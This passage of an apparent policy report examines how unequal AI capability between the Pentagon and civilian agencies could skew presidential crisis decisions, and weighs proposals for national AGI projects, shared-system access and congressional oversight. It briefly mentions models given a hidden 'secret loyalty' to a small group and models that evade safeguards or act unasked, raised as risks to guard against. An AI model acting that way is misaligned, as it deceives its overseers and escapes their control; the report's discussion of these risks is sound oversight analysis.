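The National Security Council staff, who coordinate departments' advice for the president, have a small budget partly because many of them are on loan from other departments, which pay their salaries. They don't need their own version of Maven to see what it produces, but they depend on others to provide that output. Even the White House's secure communications come from a military unit that is administratively part of DISA, the Pentagon's network agency. The administration also cut the council's staff sharply in 2025, so fewer people can question what the departments send.

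The AI gap between civilian agencies and the military may be small for ordinary office work. Civilian agencies can get commercial chatbots cheaply, and a diplomat can use one to summarise a speech as easily as an officer can. The gap is probably widest for work with secret material.

### How an imbalance could affect a crisis

A defence organisation with much better AI could supply more information than other departments. Maven can report the movement of missile launchers within minutes, whereas an embassy may need days to learn whether the enemy's leaders are divided. Schub found that defence officials already told presidents more about military forces than other officials did, and expressed less doubt. AI would widen this gap if it is more useful for counting launchers than for judging intentions. But language models could narrow it, because they can process far more speeches, newspapers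 and diplomatic reports than a small embassy staff can read.

A department with more information can win an argument even when it is wrong. In 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had only a few hundred people, rejected the majority view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was right, but its dissent did not stop the invasion.

The Pentagon could also offer the president more detailed options than diplomats do. Military planners already prepare several courses of action, and AI systems can help generate them. With better models, planners might present five strike plans, each with forces, timings and expected losses, while diplomats offered a general proposal to negotiate. The president could ask for a better diplomatic plan, but a tired leader with an hour to decide might choose from the options available. The "None of the above" test illustrates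 the danger, since a useful form of cooperation was missing from the options until the researchers let the models suggest it.

Speed could matter even if every department eventually gave equally good advice. The first detailed account of a crisis can shape the questions that everyone asks afterwards. A quick military plan may also make waiting seem more dangerous than it is, particularly if officials think the enemy has similar tools. Diplomacy needs speed too. In October 1962, a long message from Khrushchev suggesting a settlement took about 12 hours to reach Washington and be translated. Today's AI could help shorten that delay.

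Faster analysis can give leaders more time to think. Kennedy had six days to decide before he announced the blockade of Cuba. A system that produced the same military assessment in an hour would have left nearly all of that time for debate, unless his advisers had taken the early answer as a reason to act early.

There is also a good case that better military AI would prevent mistakes. An AI system could save many lives by warning a president that a quick strike would fall short, as the Air Force warned Kennedy, or by recognising a school from last week's images.

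This argument is strongest for mistakes about things sensors can detect. It also assumes that the president receives the analysis with its caveats included.

No experiment described here gave one group of advisers a better model than another and then measured what the leader decided. Researchers could test this by adapting the game that Lamparth and colleagues used. In some teams, only the players representing the Pentagon would have a frontier model. In others, every player would have it, and a third set of teams would play without AI. If the teams where only the Pentagon players had the model chose force more often than the teams where everyone did, that would be the most direct evidence so far that an imbalance matters.

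## Proposals for a national AI project and for spreading capability

A government that wants more AI capability could start a large project of its own or help more of its departments use the models companies already sell. Plans for a large project are mostly about a race with China, with much less about which officials could use the resulting AI.

### Plans for a central project

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, but also said it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

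The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, which would do most of the work. The recommendation doesn't specify which agency would run the programme or which departments could use the AGI. It gives the defence secretary one task, awarding a "DX rating" to items that AI projects need. Under the Pentagon's priority system, suppliers must fill orders rated DO before ordinary commercial ones, and orders rated DX before both. If a factory could make only ten transformers in a month and a DX-rated data centre needed eight, a shipyard with a DO rating could take the last two and an unrated hospital would have to wait. The Pentagon could therefore influence the project even if a civilian agency ran it. But the rating works because few programmes have it, and if a whole industry had it, AI companies would have to compete with each other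 for supplies.

Two commissioners discussed the idea's progress with Axios (2025) in February 2025, but Congress has not created the programme. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* attributes the proposal to Congress, but it came only from congressional advisers. The order that began the Genesis Mission also invoked the Manhattan Project, but the mission doesn't aim at AGI.

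In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, once officials understood what was coming. Companies might work for the project much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, with the leading researchers in secure buildings. The project would focus on defence first and civilian uses later. His deadline hasn't passed. The government has become more involved since he wrote, for example by placing export controls on Anthropic's models, but companies still own the models and decide what to train.

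In an AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva, member states would pay roughly in proportion to their national income and share the machines. CERN's founding convention also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. In February 2025 the European Commission compared its plan for AI "gigafactories" to CERN. It proposed €20 billion for these computing centres, which would have about 100,000 chips each and serve companies and researchers, but they would have no common research programme. CERN's yearly budget is between one and two billion dollars, less than the likely cost of one frontier training run today. Publication would also be harder than in physics, because anyone could use a published model to look for weaknesses in computer networks.

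In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines the idea of an AGI project run by several governments. One note includes a draft treaty, and its author tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable. However, the note is unfinished, and the author doesn't plan to continue it.

Forethought's earlier paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a single project for the United States and its allies. It concludes that centralising the work would probably do more harm than good, though it calls the question very uncertain. It also describes a compromise in which a central project would only train and test models. The project would share models nearly as capable as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them.

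| Plan | Who would pay | Who would run it | Who could use the result | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission | Congress | Companies, under an unnamed agency | Not specified | Congress has not created it |
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Companies and Congress | Government and companies together | Defence first, civilian users later | No such project is publicly known |
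| Forethought's compromise | Not specified | One central project | Several companies and their customers | A proposal only |
| Laboratory like CERN | Member states | An international staff | Members, and perhaps the public | No governments have founded one |

### The case for defence control

The main argument for putting the Pentagon in charge is that it could protect the work from theft. Someone who copies a model's weights gets much of the benefit of research that cost billions. A project close to the government could use the government's best defences against spies, and a single project would have fewer security systems to break into than five projects with their own.

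A single national project would be a more valuable target than any one of several companies, and Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks, possibly before its defences were ready. Military control would not guarantee security. The Army guarded the Manhattan Project, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. The government could instead set a high security standard for several companies and help them meet it. Forethought says it could change its mind if it turned out that only a single project could be made secure enough, but nobody has yet shown this.

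A second argument for a merged project is its scale. If five companies had equal numbers of chips, a merged project would have five times as many as any of them. This could give the United States a longer lead over China, which could make the race safer by giving the leader time to slow down and test a dangerous model. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced chips. The merged project might also be slower to adopt new ideas. Some estimates put the best Chinese models only about three months behind the best American ones, which would leave little time for caution with or without a merger.

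Forethought argues that several AI projects can survive rising costs if the market is large enough, contrary to the view that those costs will force AI into one project anyway. If each project costs *C* and they share revenue *R* equally, *n* projects can cover their costs as long as *R*/*n* is at least *C*. With costs of $3 billion each and total revenue of $12 billion, up to four projects can do so. The model is simplified, since nearly all customers may choose the best product, but it shows that high costs alone don't lead to a monopoly.

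The Pentagon could also start sooner than a new civilian agency because it already has secure sites, staff with clearances, flexible contracts and the power to award DX ratings. But Congress could give other agencies several of these advantages. Mahmood suggests letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay and hiring rules, as the Pentagon can. Even with its legal powers, the Pentagon has not been quick to build large computing systems.

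### The case against it

Defence control would probably make more research secret, so fewer outsiders could find mistakes the way university cryptographers did when they objected to the short DES key. Supporters can reply that companies already hide much of their best work, and that publishing it would sometimes help attackers.

A defence organisation might also neglect uses that matter to diplomats, such as judging whether a rival government would accept a compromise. This is less of a problem with a general-purpose model than with a weapon, because the same model can help both officers and diplomats. A civilian owner wouldn't necessarily have broader aims. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, spent most of its early budget on weapons.

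Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good models to the public, while a single project could keep its best model for itself. Insiders could also more easily give its model a secret loyalty, so that it served one person or small group while appearing to follow its official instructions. With several projects, more independent experts would know enough to notice. If the Pentagon ran the only project, the same organisation would control the country's most capable AI and its armed forces.

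The Pentagon has a civilian head, inspectors, and congressional committees that control its budget, while most AI companies answer to fewer outsiders. But a government can change the rules that restrain its own project, and Forethought argues that such rules therefore protect less than competition between several projects would. A single civilian project under the same president would have the same weakness, so the argument about power counts more against having only one project than against the Pentagon in particular.

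### Equal access to a shared system

Civilian agencies might not need their own project if they could use a shared government system. The Pentagon has said its proposed data centres would serve the whole government. Giving civilian agencies a legal right to use them would help, but departments could remain very unequal if one department controlled the queue, the data and the clearances.

Suppose the Pentagon runs a classified system that can handle 1,000 requests an hour, and the law gives the State Department an equal right to use it. In a normal week, the Pentagon sends 600 requests an hour and the State Department 100, and both get immediate answers. In a crisis, the Pentagon sends 2,000 an hour and the State Department 200. The State Department's share of the answers then depends on which requests the system handles first.

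| Rule for the queue | State Department requests answered per hour | Pentagon requests answered per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | About 91 | About 909 |
| Military operations first | 0 | 1,000 |
| 200 places an hour reserved for the State Department | 200 | 800 |

Under the first rule, the queue would grow by 1,200 requests every hour, and after five hours a diplomat's new question would wait six hours for an answer. Under the second rule, the State Department would get nothing until military demand fell below 1,000 requests an hour. If places were reserved for diplomats, the system could answer all their requests, and the Pentagon would lose only about 12 percent of what it would get under the first rule. Yearly statistics could hide the problem, because a system that shut diplomats out for five days in a crisis would still have been open to them for almost 99 percent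 of the year.

Even without a queue, the two departments could get different answers from the same model. Suppose a diplomat asks whether an enemy's troops are preparing to attack. The system searches only the files the diplomat's account can open, which might include embassy reports but not the Pentagon's intercepted messages. The State Department might have 60 analysts, with only four cleared to see those messages. If those four work in shifts, there might be one person available at night to question the Pentagon's conclusion.

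Congress or the president could address each of these problems by reserving capacity for crises, giving an office outside the Pentagon control of the queue, and requiring departments to share data and grant security clearances to enough of each other's staff. The State Department could also run a copy of the model on its own classified machines. A few dozen chips would cost a few million dollars, plus the cost of a secure building and staff. This system would serve far fewer users than the Pentagon's, but no one outside the State Department could lower the priority of its diplomats' requests.

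### Multiple advocacy

The idea that a leader should make departments more equal before listening to them is older than today's AI. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, Alexander George (1972) proposed turning conflicts between departments into a balanced debate in front of the president. He didn't expect this to happen naturally, since the department with the most influence or the best information might win regardless of the merits of its case.

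George set three conditions. The departments must not differ too much in influence, expertise, information, analytical staff or skill at persuasion. The president or someone close to the president must take part and manage the process. There must also be enough time for debate. Better AI could directly upset the balance between departments by giving one more information and analysis than the others. It could also free up time for debate, but *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* notes that crises put particular strain on this kind of debate just when a president most needs it.

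George wanted the national security adviser to act as "custodian" of the process. Burke (2024), in *The National Security Advisor and Staff*, lists the custodian's six tasks, including strengthening weaker advocates, finding people to argue for unpopular options, opening new channels of information and arranging independent checks of a plan's assumptions. With AI, strengthening a weaker advocate could mean giving diplomats a model and analysts as good as the Pentagon's. George thought the custodian should not also advise on policy, defend it in public or carry it out, because doing so would make it harder to be fair.

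In *Comment*, I. M. Destler (1972) replied that George had defined the custodian's duties carefully but paid little attention to where the custodian's power would come from. A cabinet secretary can ignore an adviser who has no department and no policy of their own. Destler also thought presidents choose between advisers as well as arguments. He quoted Theodore Sorensen, an aide to President Kennedy, who wrote that a president will listen more closely to the official who must carry out a decision than to a mere "kibitzer". The Pentagon would carry out a military strike, so its advice could weigh more than the State Department's even if both had the same AI.

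George (1972), in *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler*, answered with cases in which he believed this kind of debate had helped presidents avoid questionable policies, namely the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958 and the Laos crisis of 1961. These were his own readings, and nobody can know what those presidents would have decided without the debate. George also counted Eisenhower's 1954 decision not to intervene in Indochina as a success, but admitted that none of the people debating it had an adequate analytical basis for their views. A balanced debate among poorly informed officials can still go wrong, which is a good reason to improve their analysis as well as their access to the president.

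Later research found other limits to multiple advocacy. Moens (1988), in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, studied four foreign policy issues from the first two years of Jimmy Carter's presidency. The method did not produce several options when the advisers already agreed, and the national security adviser could sometimes help by joining the argument. Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, describes research by Paul Kowert suggesting that some presidents do best with conflicting advice while others are more comfortable with consensus.

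The adviser's role has never become as neutral as George wanted. Daalder and Destler (2019) say the adviser must give the president confidential advice while representing other departments fairly. Henry Kissinger was both national security adviser and secretary of state from 1973 to 1975, and Marco Rubio took on both jobs in 2025. Holding both jobs gives the adviser some of the power that Destler thought was missing, but it also lets the head of one competing department judge the debate.

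### Separate analysts and competing assessments

The State Department and the president's staff need people who can question an AI system's results. In December 2025 the government announced the Tech Force, a programme to place 1,000 technical staff in federal agencies for one or two years, with teams of 30 to 40 in most large agencies. Mahmood proposes that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of their salaries, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. A team of 35 at the State Department would then cost about $5.3 million a year, of which the department would pay $3.5 million. That is a small sum for a large department, and clearances may be a bigger obstacle, because someone on a one-year term could spend much of it waiting for access to secret material.

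The president's staff also need direct access to information. In the late 1940s the National Security Council depended on papers written by the State Department or the Pentagon. After the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, Kennedy created the White House Situation Room, and his staff began to receive diplomatic cables and other reports directly. Burke notes that the staff then gained more control over the State Department, clearing its important outgoing messages and sometimes writing them. A strong AI team in the White House, meant to check the departments' advice, could similarly end up replacing it.

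A second assessment is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first. If two teams are each wrong one time in five and their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in 25. But if both copy the same model's errors, both could be wrong one time in five. Using models from different companies would help, though models trained on similar data may still share some errors.

Competition can also make an estimate worse. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, use secret material to challenge its view of the Soviet Union. Most of the panel's members already thought the CIA was too complacent. The panel predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. A second team therefore needs members with different views, and someone has to compare its forecasts with what happened.

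### Oversight by Congress

Congress can't judge the balance of AI capability between departments if it doesn't know what AI they use. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would mainly cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

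The bill would require the companies to tell the Pentagon who can access their models' weights, and whether a model has evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have to report the theft of weights or another national security incident within 72 hours, and serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days of realising they were important. At least every 90 days, they would certify that their information was still accurate. The bill had not become law by early December, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January.

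Under these rules, the Pentagon would learn much more about its suppliers, including problems it might otherwise discover during a war. The rules would do less to help Congress supervise the Pentagon, because the companies would report to the Pentagon. A company also can't report how commanders use its model on a classified network that it can't see.

To find out whether diplomats have fair access to a shared system, lawmakers would need to know how long each department waited, and how many requests it gave up on, during the system's busiest hours. They would also need staff who could interpret those figures. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office now do some of that work, and they could examine the system's records directly instead of relying on the Pentagon's summary.
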